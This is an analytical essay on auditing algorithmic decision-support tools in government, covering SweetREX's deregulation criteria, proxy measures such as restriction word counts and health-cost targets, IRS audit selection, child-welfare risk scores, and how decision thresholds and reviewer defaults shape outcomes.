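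The consequences of a value judgment matter as well as how disputed it is, and the most disputed judgments aren't always the most consequential. A missing "not" is a typing error that both reviewers would recognise, but correcting it could reverse a duty that businesses have followed for years. The agency needs a lawyer to check the correction, though it may not need the director to make a political decision. The choice between "chairman" and "chair" on a form could start a political argument but affect almost nothing else. The supervised hours are both disputed and consequential, so the agency should decide on them openly and with the most care.

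### An official line

ACUS drew a similar line in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), a recommendation on using software to review existing rules. It advised agencies to consider such tools for finding rules that are "outmoded or redundant", contain typing errors or wrong cross-references, or overlap with other rules. It did not address tools for "more complex tasks", such as finding rules that an agency should change, strengthen or eliminate to better serve a law's goals or reduce burdens.

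This is close to the result of the two-reviewer test, but ACUS reached it for a different reason. It left out the complex tasks because agencies had only just begun to use these tools and the risks and benefits were still unclear; it did not argue that the tasks were political. On that reasoning, better software could remove the objection. Software has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current model may well find overlaps and legal conflicts that earlier tools missed. But a better model won't settle the two reviewers' disagreement about the supervised hours, because that disagreement does not come from poor software.

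The line is also weak because "outmoded" is one of the approved criteria. An agency could describe in-person inspections as outmoded and use a tool to flag them without going beyond the recommendation. ACUS did add some protection by recommending that the officials who decide on rules carefully assess a tool's output before relying on it, and that agencies explain how a tool contributed to any new rulemaking.

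ACUS treated strengthening a rule the same way as eliminating one. A tool that looks for rules that are too weak would need as much political judgment as one that looks for rules that are too burdensome, so an auditor should be equally suspicious of both.

### SweetREX and its nine criteria

Two years later, DOGE built a tool for the kind of work that ACUS had left out. According to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government Regulation*, the tool was meant to find sections of regulations that no statute requires and speed up the process of changing them. It is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Sweet and other DOGE associates developed it at HUD, mainly with Google's Gemini models. In August 2025 the White House budget office hosted a video call about the tool with staff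 from agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department.

The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* describes slides dated 1 July 2025 that outline a plan for a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find roughly 100,000 to eliminate. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem treat this as the same tool as SweetREX in *FAR from the APA*, on the blog Notice & Comment. The projected savings in the slides were $1.5 trillion a year, as Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US regulations*. According to the slides, the tool had also made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

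SweetREX's actual effect is unknown. A White House spokesperson told the Post that the work was at an early stage and that no single plan had been approved. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the government's published rule changes show whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule because of SweetREX. A decision about 1,083 sections in a spreadsheet does not mean that those sections were repealed. The case is still useful because the criteria are public.

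HUD's guide lists nine of them. The table sorts them by what it would take to settle a disagreement about a rule.

| | The tool should flag a rule that... | Kind | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Legal | A court's reading of the statute |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns | Legal | A court's reading of the Constitution |
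| 3 | rests on an unlawful handover of Congress's power | Legal | A court's ruling on the statute behind the rule |
| 4 | deals with a major issue without clear authority from Congress | Legal, with some policy in "major" | A court's ruling |
| 5 | costs private parties more than it seems to benefit the public | Policy | A decision about which costs and benefits count, and how much |
| 6 | unjustifiably holds back things like innovation | Policy | A decision about what justifies holding them back |
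| 7 | puts undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises | Policy | A decision about how much is undue |
| 8 | only repeats its statute | Textual | A comparison of the two texts |
| 9 | classifies people by race or treats them differently because of it | Partly textual, partly legal | The text of the rule, then a court |

Criterion 8 comes closest to what ACUS endorsed. Two reviewers comparing the rule with the statute would usually agree on whether the rule adds anything. For criterion 9, reviewers can settle the first question, whether a rule mentions race, by searching the text. But suppose a rule requires landlords to record tenants' race so that officials can detect discrimination. The reviewers might disagree about whether this is the kind of racial classification the criterion means, and they would very likely disagree about whether it is a reason to delete the rule.

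The legal criteria need their own group. They fail the two-reviewer test because good lawyers with different politics often disagree about the best reading of a statute. But a court can settle that disagreement, and lawyers have to argue from texts and precedents instead of from what they would like the law to be. Criterion 4 is the most political. It draws on the major questions doctrine, the principle that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide issues of great economic or political importance, and people's views of which issues are important enough will partly follow their politics.

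Lawyers of either party should be able to agree about some of the tool's legal mistakes. According to Thubron, one HUD employee said the tool got the law wrong and reported that the people who drafted certain rules had misunderstood it. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop they doubted that a language model could apply *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* at all. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The official objected that the ruling only vaguely describes how Congress can hand decisions to agencies. Models have improved since, so this may now underestimate their legal reasoning. But under the ruling, courts still decide what a statute means, even if an agency used software to interpret it.

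HUD's wording shows which criteria are policy criteria. The guide describes criteria 5 and 7 as "based on a high-level policy consideration" and criterion 6 as "reflecting a high-level policy judgment". It doesn't explain "high-level", which probably means the model should make a broad judgment without studying costs and benefits in detail. A slide on the model's inputs lists statutes and other documents about legal authority, but no data on costs or accidents.

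### The column that asks a legal question

The reviewers' spreadsheet has a column headed "Statutorily Required", where the tool enters YES or NO for each section of a regulation. Whether a statute requires a rule is a legal question, and an odd one for this purpose, because NO covers both rules that the statute forbids and rules that it leaves to the agency's choice. For example, if Congress tells an agency that it "may" set safety standards for rented homes, a standard for smoke alarms is lawful but not required, so the correct entry is NO.

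An unlawful rule must be removed, but whether to keep a lawful, optional one is a policy decision, and the answer NO is not a reason for either choice. HUD's guide partly allows for this by letting reviewers keep a section that is "necessary for another reason". But a reviewer who sees NO in a column about legal requirements could easily conclude that the lawyers or the software have already made the decision.

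HUD has not released anything showing how the nine criteria feed into the column. If the policy criteria affect the answer, a judgment about undue burdens can turn into a finding about what the law requires. If they don't, they presumably affect only the tool's proposals to delete parts of a section, which appear in fields labelled "Non Compliant". A reader would then see a clause that the model rated too costly for businesses described as though it broke a rule.

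The guide later makes a more sensible division, in which reviewers suggest a fast procedure for routine changes, such as minor corrections and the removal of "clearly obsolete" provisions, and a slower one with public comment for deletions that might be controversial. This is a version of the two-reviewer test, but reviewers apply it only after the tool has recommended the deletion, and they have to guess what other people will find controversial. Agencies would do better to sort the criteria before running the tool.

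### The defence that the president ordered it

There is a good case that SweetREX's policy is not hidden. HUD states in the guide that it derived the criteria from *Loper Bright* and from an executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025, *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, which anyone could read, told agencies to identify seven classes of regulations, and criteria 1 to 7 correspond to them. An elected president had announced that the government would look for rules that burden small businesses, and officials built a tool to do so. On this view, someone voters can hold responsible made the policy choice in public, and the tool only carries it out. Whether a president may impose such criteria on every agency is a separate question.

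The defence works well for the general direction of the policy, since anyone who had read the order would expect a tool based on it to weigh costs to business. It works less well for the details. The order covers rules that "significantly and unjustifiably" impede innovation, energy production and other listed goals, but criterion 6 drops "significantly". The order's last class is rules that impose undue burdens on small business "and" impede private enterprise. Criterion 7 requires only an undue burden on small businesses "or" private enterprises, so a burden on a large company is enough.

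One change partly narrows the test instead. The order covers rules whose public benefits do not outweigh their costs, which includes ties. Criterion 5 excludes ties by requiring costs that outweigh the benefits, although they only have to "appear" to. All these differences may come from loose paraphrase, and the unreleased prompt may follow the order more closely. But similar small changes turned "advance" into "relate at all" in the humanities grants case, so an auditor should compare the two texts word by word.

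Criteria 8 and 9 match none of the order's seven classes. They don't come from *Loper Bright* either, which concerns how courts should read statutes. Deleting rules that only repeat a statute may be harmless, and the administration has openly opposed race-based policies elsewhere. But someone added both criteria to the list, and the guide names no other source for them.

The order also separates legal objections from policy objections, which the spreadsheet combines. It directs agencies to review their rules for consistency with "law and Administration policy", and the heading of the relevant section distinguishes unlawful regulations from regulations that undermine the national interest. Agencies must send the White House office that reviews regulations a list "identified by class", so a reader could tell whether an agency thought a rule was illegal or only too expensive. HUD could keep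 all nine criteria and restore this distinction by splitting the column in two, with one column recording whether the statute requires, permits or forbids the rule and the other naming any policy criterion behind a proposed deletion.

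## Checking what is measured in place of what is meant

If HUD split the column, a reviewer could see which criterion led to each flag, but not what the tool checked when applying it. The tool checks a stand-in measure, which is recorded information it uses in place of what the criterion names.

An auditor can check a stand-in measure in four steps:

1. Say what people mean by the word, without thinking about the data yet.
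2. Say exactly what the tool records or counts.
3. Work out which cases score too high or too low because the two differ, and who gains and loses from that.
4. Find another measure the agency could have used, and see how the list changes.

At the hypothetical licensing agency, the director calls a rule burdensome if it asks too much of people for the good it does, but the tool records only hours and fees. A rule that prevents many injuries therefore gets too high a burden score. This suits people who want to enter the trade quickly and could hurt their clients. The agency could instead have counted the complaints it has on file from licence holders. This would probably move salon inspections up the list, because salon owners complain more than newly hired aides do. Complaints don't measure burden exactly either, but if the two lists differ a lot, the director should know that before choosing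 one.

### "Outdated": age in place of obsolescence

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its regulations through RegExplorer, a text-analysis tool from the consulting firm Deloitte. The department called the pilot "AI for Deregulation", as Sharkey reports in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2023). HHS gave the main results in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, a rule it issued in January 2021. It found that 85 percent of the regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. Nearly 300 citations pointed to sections that no longer existed, and more than 50 provisions required paper submissions in triplicate or quadruplicate.

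A citation to a missing section is clearly out of date, and hardly anyone needs four paper copies of a form. The 85 percent is much harder to interpret, because a rule can go unedited for 30 years either because everyone has forgotten it or because it still works. A rule against smoking near oxygen tanks, for example, would need no more changes now than it did in 1985. And a rule that an agency edited last year may still refer to equipment that hospitals have thrown out. A tool that treats a lack of edits as a sign of obsolescence will tend to flag old protections that nobody has needed to change. This hurts the people who rely on those protections and helps businesses that find them inconvenient to present repeal as routine cleanup.

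Even "not edited" needs a measure. *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier versions of the RegData database of federal regulations treated a part of the code as updated when its word count changed by at least 1 percent. The database missed the update if an agency replaced 500 words with 500 different ones, and it could record an update when two electronic editions of the same text differed slightly. It now uses the dates printed in the regulations, which is more accurate, but a date doesn't show whether the agency rewrote a rule or only changed the punctuation.

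HHS used the results of its pilot in two different ways. For *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020), the tool picked out "candidate" provisions that could be outmoded, and department experts checked them. The rule that followed made only small corrections, including to nearly 100 citations. For example, it deleted a reference to a standard for low-fat cottage cheese that the government had revoked in 1996. The stand-in did little harm here because HHS used it only to choose what the experts would read.

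Two months later, HHS cited the 85 percent figure in support of a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them in time. HHS took the lack of edits as a sign that it wasn't reviewing its rules, rather than arguing that every unedited regulation was obsolete. That inference is more reasonable but still shaky, since an office can review a rule and decide to leave it alone. The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) later overstated the figure, reporting that HHS had found that its pre-1990 regulations "had never been edited", with no mention of the other 15 percent. It also recast the demands for extra paper copies as "overlaps in obligations".

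The date on which HHS last evaluated a rule would have been closer to what it wanted to know than the date of the last edit. Every section in which HHS corrected a citation in 2020 now has a recent edit, although nobody had reconsidered what the section requires. The Regulatory Flexibility Act, a 1980 law that HHS cites at length in the expiry rule, lists the time since the last evaluation among the factors agencies are to consider when they review rules that affect small businesses. The other factors include the continued need for the rule, complaints about it, and how far it overlaps with other rules.

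An agency can also test a stand-in on cases where it already knows the answer. Sharkey describes a three-month trial in which tools from two Dutch organisations searched the rules on subsidies for portable oxygen systems. Officials had already found contradictions in these rules, and the tools found the same ones. To test "unedited" as a stand-in for "outdated", an agency could ask its experts to judge 50 old rules, half of them unedited, and see whether the unedited ones are obsolete more often. Sharkey also interviewed officials from eight other agencies, and some suggested using software to flag long-unedited regulations for review. If people then read the flagged regulations, this would be a sensible way to decide which to review first.

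HHS withdrew the expiry rule in 2022, before it took effect. In May 2025, HHS asked the public to identify "outdated or unnecessary" regulations. This replaced age with another proxy, the opinions of people with the time and motivation to respond. HHS also committed to President Trump's target of ten repeals for every new rule, under which removing an obsolete citation counts as much as removing a safety standard.

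### "Burdensome": counting "shall" and "must"

The most widely used count of American regulation is RegData, which began in 2012 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the software searches the federal code for "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited", and counts each occurrence as a restriction. The total for 2021 was 1,321,041. The US transport department built a dashboard on the same software to analyse its rules and, according to Sharkey, to estimate their "regulatory load". Several states also use such counts. A 2022 Ohio law, which identifies restrictions by a similar list of words, ordered agencies to cut theirs by 30 percent by mid-2025.

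McLaughlin and colleagues call the count a proxy for the number of restrictions. Anyone who uses it to find burdensome rules is adding a second stand-in, because the number of restrictions then has to represent how much they cost people. Two invented rules show the difference:

- *Form rule.* "A salon must file Form 7 each January. The form must be typed. It must be signed. It must be dated."
- *Practice rule.* "A home-care aide must complete 60 hours of supervised practice before visiting clients alone."

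The software counts four restrictions in the form rule and one in the practice rule. Raising the required practice from 60 hours to 600 would leave the count at one, because the software doesn't measure how severe a requirement is. It doesn't measure benefits either, so the count would be the same whether the supervised practice prevented a hundred injuries a year or none. The agency could also cut the form rule's count from four to one by writing "A salon must file a typed, signed and dated Form 7 each January", without changing what salon owners have to do.

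The software also doesn't account for who has to obey a rule. It counts "The agency must answer every application within 30 days" as a restriction, although the sentence restricts the agency and helps applicants. An agency could lower its count by deleting this sentence, and so make life harder for the people whose burdens it was supposed to reduce.

McLaughlin and colleagues found a real case in which the count fell for the wrong reason. It dropped by 5,606 between 2021 and 2022, which surprised them because it had fallen only a handful of times since 1970. They traced the drop to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency, which had moved requirements out of the federal code and into separate documents that the code refers to. These actions removed 9,678 restrictions from the count, which would otherwise have risen by 4,072. Businesses still had to follow the requirements, but now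 had to look them up in the separate documents.

The makers of RegData have a good answer to some of this. QuantGov, which publishes the data, points out that people used to measure regulation by counting pages, and that some programmes run to hundreds of pages with few restrictions. In *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting*, Jones and McLaughlin (2022) concede that costs and benefits matter more than counts, but argue that a government trying to limit its total amount of regulation needs a measure that is practical to apply to all of it. When President Trump ordered agencies in 2017 to remove two regulations for every new one, officials chose to measure costs to society. Those costs are so hard to estimate that, by one calculation Jones and McLaughlin cite, the policy covered only about 1 percent of regulations a year.

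Jones and McLaughlin also argue that a simple count gives a starting point for comparison. Canada's government says it cut the yearly cost of paperwork for business by $60.5 million between 2012 and 2020, but nobody can say whether this is a lot without knowing the original total, which is unknown. British Columbia counted its requirements in 2001 and has since cut them by nearly half. Jones and McLaughlin cite a study McLaughlin co-wrote, which found that these cuts raised the province's economic growth. However, McLaughlin helped create RegData, and many other things affect a province's growth.

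The table shows how three measures would treat the two invented rules. The Standard Cost Model, which the Dutch government developed in the 1990s, adds up what businesses spend on giving information to the government or others. It leaves out fees, equipment and costs to individual citizens.

| Measure | Form rule | Practice rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 4 restrictions | 1 restriction | Severity and benefits |
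| Standard Cost Model | A few minutes of the owner's time each year | Nothing, because practice isn't paperwork | Most costs other than paperwork, and all benefits |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Probably too small to study | 60 hours of each aide's time, against injuries prevented | Rules that nobody has the money to study |

The form rule is more burdensome by the two cheaper measures, though almost any aide would disagree. Only the cost-benefit analysis includes effects on clients, and an agency with 1,000 rules can't afford one for each.

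The makers' defence of the word count is much stronger for tracking a total than for choosing which rules to cut. A total of more than a million restrictions mixes trivial and severe ones, so a large change probably means something. In a ranking of individual rules, nothing averages out, and a fussy rule about a form will rank above a demanding one about training. A decision-support tool has to choose among individual rules, so an auditor who finds that it uses a word count should ask for a second measure. The agency could, for example, properly estimate the costs and benefits of the rules near the top of the list.

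An auditor should also ask which documents the tool covers. When British Columbia first inventoried its requirements, 53 percent were in forms, manuals and other guidance, and only 29 percent were in regulations. RegData's federal count covers only regulations. By 2023 McLaughlin and colleagues were using large language models to identify which industries each rule affects, but they still counted restrictions with the same five expressions.

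### "In need": spending in place of illness

The best-known example of a bad stand-in comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more time with nurses. The study covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

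Spending is a natural proxy for medical need because sick people usually cost more and insurers have spending records for everyone. But the American health system spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that many Black patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, and that some trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. The tool treated lower spending as lower need. Among patients right at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

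The tool didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An auditor who had tested its predictions against actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results instead.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target variable. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of patients by score. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, their share nearly doubled to 26.7 percent, although the change takes up only one line in a technical document.

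People often quote two other figures from this study, 17.7 and 46.5 percent, which come from a separate exercise. In it, the researchers kept the original scores and replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The resulting 46.5 percent shows how large the bias was, but the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what an agency could achieve by choosing another target.

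Chronic conditions are still a stand-in for need. Diabetes appears in a patient's record only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are, the same kind of error that spending caused. The sickest patients also aren't always the ones who would benefit most from extra help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that agencies should judge such tools by their effect on people's lives, since a model can predict accurately without improving anything. A care programme could do this by offering places at random to some eligible patients and seeing who improves.

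The fourth step of the check can also include what an office did before it had a tool. Liu and colleagues describe research on American housing vouchers, where the old priority categories were a loose mix of health needs, ties to the area and traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help. An auditor who compares a new score only with an ideal measure may forget that the practical alternative is a list like this.

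The gap also matters more when help is scarce. Suppose a clinic ranks 100 patients from the north of a city and 100 from the south. The top 20 include 18 northerners and 2 southerners, while the top 100 include 50 of each. If the clinic has 100 places, both groups are equally likely to get one, but if it has only 20, northerners are nine times as likely. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that under a strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources run out. An auditor should therefore compare measures at the number of places the agency has.

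The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. This required no new data because the insurers already had the diagnoses on file.

### "Risky": which mistakes a tax agency looks for

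The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it uses software to help choose which ones to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race and didn't use it to select returns. The researchers didn't have it either, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Their estimate of race is also a stand-in measure, and they acknowledged its errors by giving a range instead of a single figure.

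Much of the difference arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. To find out why, the researchers used IRS audits of randomly chosen returns, which show how much tax people owed whether or not their returns looked suspicious. They built models with different goals to select claimants for audit.

A "risky" tax return could be one that probably contains a mistake, or one on which the government stands to lose a lot of money. Suppose one claimant has a 90 percent chance of having claimed $500 too much, and another has a 30 percent chance of owing an extra $10,000 on business income. A model that predicts whether an audit will find any error picks the first, while a model that predicts how much money an audit will recover picks the second, because the IRS would recover an average of $3,000 (30 percent of $10,000) rather than $450.

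Elzayn and colleagues found that the goal set for the models changed who would face an audit. When the goal was to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax, the models did not select Black claimants at a higher rate than others. The rate for Black claimants tended to rise when the goal was to avoid audits that find nothing, or to find only wrongly claimed credits and ignore other unpaid tax. Each of these goals seems sensible for a tax office, and none mentions race.

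The goals that produced the disparity have arguments in their favor. An audit that finds nothing wastes an honest person's time. The IRS can check a simple claim for a credit by mail, while an audit of business income takes a trained examiner much longer. Congress has also pressed the agency for years to reduce wrongly paid credits. But better prediction won't settle these arguments, because they are about what tax enforcement is for.

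In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits, and changes to how the agency selects returns.

### "Risky": past removals in place of danger to a child

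In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to investigate. The staff want to know how much danger the child is in, but the tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

A child's removal from home is a serious event that the county records reliably, but the county's caseworkers and judges decide when it happens. If they have been quicker to remove children from poor families than children in similar danger from richer families, the model will learn to give poor families higher scores. Danger that nobody has acted on won't appear in the target.

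*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at two civil-liberties and human-rights organisations, examined the values that such design choices had built into the tool. The model drew on county records about jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental-health care. These records include parents who use a public clinic but not those who see a private therapist. Some of the model's inputs recorded whether a person had ever been in one of these systems, which a family could do nothing to change. When a call concerned several children, staff saw the highest of their scores, which makes a high score more likely for a large family.

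The county could reply that these records help predict removals, and that ignoring them might mean missing children in danger. That argument is serious, but it depends on how well removal indicates harm. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020), some of whom had developed the tool, tested this in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals*. They compared the scores with hospital records, which the county's caseworkers don't control, and found that children with high scores went to hospital with injuries more often.

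The hospital comparison is the right kind of test, and it makes it unlikely that the tool predicts only the county's own habits. It is less informative about neglect, which often leaves no injury. It also doesn't show whether the score is equally accurate for families with extensive records and families with few, so an auditor would want separate comparisons for families who use public services and families who don't.

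The first version of the county's tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, which depends partly on how watchful or hostile the neighbours are. The county dropped that target in a 2018 revision and kept only the prediction of removal. Oregon stopped using a similar tool, based partly on Allegheny's example, in 2022, according to the Associated Press.

### How data scientists settle on a stand-in

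The people who build such models usually know that their targets are imperfect. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists and found that they rely heavily on the data they already have. They also asked how the data scientists decide that a target is good enough. In interviews of about an hour, participants described a past project and then chose a target for an invented one, which concerned either patients with high "medical acuity" or students who were "academically at-risk". The interviewers then showed them charts of how well a model could predict each candidate target and asked them to reconsider their choice.

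The data scientists were flexible about validity, or whether the target measured what it was supposed to, but they often set a fixed minimum for how well a model had to predict the target. One decided whether to go ahead with a project by checking whether the model scored at least 0.7 on a common accuracy scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance. None of them had a comparable minimum for validity. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because a single figure can summarise predictive performance, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

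There is steady pressure to choose a target that is easy to predict. One participant wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already in the model. The predictions would improve, but partly because the model was now predicting something close to its own inputs. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

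Guerdan and colleagues identified five strategies data scientists used to define targets: swapping one target for another, borrowing targets from earlier projects, combining several outcomes into one, adjusting a definition bit by bit, and using an easier-to-obtain measure after checking it against a better one. Borrowing can spread a mistake, since each new team can point to the last one as a precedent. One participant suggested predicting whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0 because other teams had done so.

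Combining outcomes can produce a target whose name covers much more than the outcomes measure. Another participant wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic". The model predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores, and a student whose grades were lower than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic. The participant had some evidence for this, having taught a first-year class and found these students more willing to copy homework. The predictions also matched who stayed at university. But a student who works night shifts or looks after a sick parent may also have lower grades than predicted, and would get the same label. If a college used the score to decide who deserved support, these students might lose help because they had too little time to study.

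The most useful of these strategies for an auditor is checking an easily collected measure against a better one. A participant who worked on an online learning platform had reading-test results from only a few schools. The team checked students' performance on an early lesson against those results, then used it as a stand-in for reading ability at the other schools. The licensing agency could do the same by asking experts to estimate the real costs and benefits of 50 rules and checking whether ranking them by hours and fees gives roughly the same order.

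Some flaws don't show up in any accuracy figure. One participant built a model to find clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already seemed ill, so the model had learned nothing about the ordinary patients it was supposed to screen. The team found no way round this and dropped the project.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied mostly on participants' memories, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It does suggest some questions for a developer. Which other targets did the team try, and why did it drop them? If it dropped a target because the target was hard to predict, what did the team lose by replacing it? The agency can record the answers under "measure" in the criteria statement, next to the stand-in it chose.

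## Checking thresholds, defaults and the burden of justification

Even a very good measure of burden would only rank the licensing agency's rules. The director would still have to decide how far down the list to cut and what happens to a rule that nobody defends.

### Calculating the threshold

If a tool gives probabilities, the agency can turn the argument from inductive risk into a calculation.

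Let p be the probability that a rule is unneeded. The agency can go wrong by cutting a needed rule, which does harm C, or by keeping an unneeded one, which does harm K. If it cuts the rule, the chance of a mistake is 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. If it keeps the rule, the expected harm is p × K. Cutting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C < p × K

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + K). The agency should therefore cut a rule only if

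p > C / (C + K)

The threshold depends only on how harmful it is to cut a needed rule compared with keeping an unneeded one. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If cutting a needed rule is four times as harmful, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

Suppose a tool gives 200 of the agency's 1,000 rules a 0.9 probability of being unnecessary, another 300 a probability of 0.6, and the remaining 500 a probability of 0.3. If these figures are accurate, the agency needs 20 rules in the top group, 120 in the middle group and 350 in the bottom group, or 490 in all.

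| How the agency weighs the two mistakes | Threshold | Rules flagged | Needed rules among them | Unneeded rules not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a needed rule is four times as bad | 0.8 | 200 | 20 | 330 |
| Both are equally bad | 0.5 | 500 | 140 | 150 |
| Keeping an unneeded rule is four times as bad | 0.2 | 1,000 | 490 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model. With the same probabilities, the director could repeal a fifth of the rulebook or all of it, and defend either as the best decision given the evidence.

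People who weigh the two harms differently will each think the other's list is a serious mistake, even if they agree about every probability. If each counts the error they consider less serious as one unit of harm and the other as four, then for someone who worries most about losing needed rules, repealing all 1,000 does 1,960 units of harm and repealing only the top 200 does 410. For someone who worries most about keeping useless rules, the figures are 490 and 1,340. In the case of the supervised hours for home-care aides, clients would bear most of the harm from losing a needed rule (C) and aides most of the harm from keeping a useless one (K), so the ratio of C to K is a contested policy choice. The agency should state it next to the threshold in the criteria statement.

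An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. A threshold of t implies that C is t / (1 − t) times K. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 for Smart Check would imply that wrongly investigating an applicant is about 1.3 times as bad as missing an application that deserved a closer look. This holds only if the score is an accurate probability, and the city may have chosen 0.56 for other reasons, such as how many investigators it had. But asking officials whether they would defend the implied ratio is a quick way to find out if anyone has considered that trade-off.

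The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If only 70 percent of the rules that score 0.9 are unneeded, the strictest list in the table contains 60 needed rules instead of 20. Using a single threshold also means treating every mistake of the same kind as equally harmful. Wrongly dropping a form is much less serious than wrongly dropping the supervised hours, so the agency might accept a threshold of 0.5 for paperwork but want 0.95 for safety training. At 0.95, the agency would be treating a wrong cut as 19 times as bad as a wrong keep.

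### When a flag only leads to a review

The agency might reply that it doesn't repeal flagged rules automatically. A wrong flag then takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so C is small and a low threshold makes sense. Doctors use the same reasoning when they screen many healthy people to find a few who are ill.

The reply is good if the reviewers rescue nearly all the needed rules that the tool flags. At a threshold of 0.2, the tool flags 490 needed rules. If reviewers rescue 90 percent of them, the agency still repeals 49, more than the 20 it would lose at a threshold of 0.8 with no review. To match that result, the reviewers would have to rescue 96 percent. The agency may still prefer the low threshold, since it gets rid of far more unneeded rules, but it can't treat wrong flags as harmless until it knows how many its reviewers catch. How many they catch depends partly on how much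 work it takes to disagree with the tool.

### SweetREX's reviewer guide

In its guide to SweetREX, HUD makes elimination the default and asks reviewers to do more work to keep a rule than to cut one. For each section of a regulation, reviewers can agree with the tool, disagree, or exclude the section for a special reason, for example because another rulemaking already covers it. The table shows what HUD asks reviewers to do when they agree or disagree.

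| Reviewer's decision | Reason the reviewer must give | What the reviewer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, as the tool recommends | None | Suggests a legal procedure and names a contact person |
| Delete, although the tool would keep | About one sentence | The same |
| Keep, as the tool recommends | None | Looks for parts of the section to delete |
| Keep, although the tool would delete | About three or four sentences | Looks for parts of the section to delete |

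A deletion that the reviewer accepts gets no further policy analysis, though the spreadsheet has columns for sign-off by the policy group's leaders and lawyers. A section that the reviewer saves goes through a second round, in which the tool may propose deleting some of its clauses. To save one of those clauses, the reviewer has to write another three or four sentences of justification. HUD also invites reviewers to suggest deletions the tool missed. They may recommend rewriting a section instead of cutting it, but only "as a last resort".

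If three or four sentences take ten minutes to write, a reviewer who wants to save 100 sections needs about two working days to write the explanations, while agreeing to delete them takes one click each. A reviewer who is fairly sure that a section is useful but has a full inbox might well accept the deletion, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

HUD also asks for a stronger justification for keeping a section than for deleting one. A reviewer who wants to keep a section should ideally explain why it is "essential for core mission functions, statutory obligations, or program integrity". For a deletion that the tool didn't recommend, a lack of statutory basis "or another reason" is enough. A standard for smoke alarms in rented homes could be hard to describe as essential to HUD's core mission even if it saved a few lives a year.

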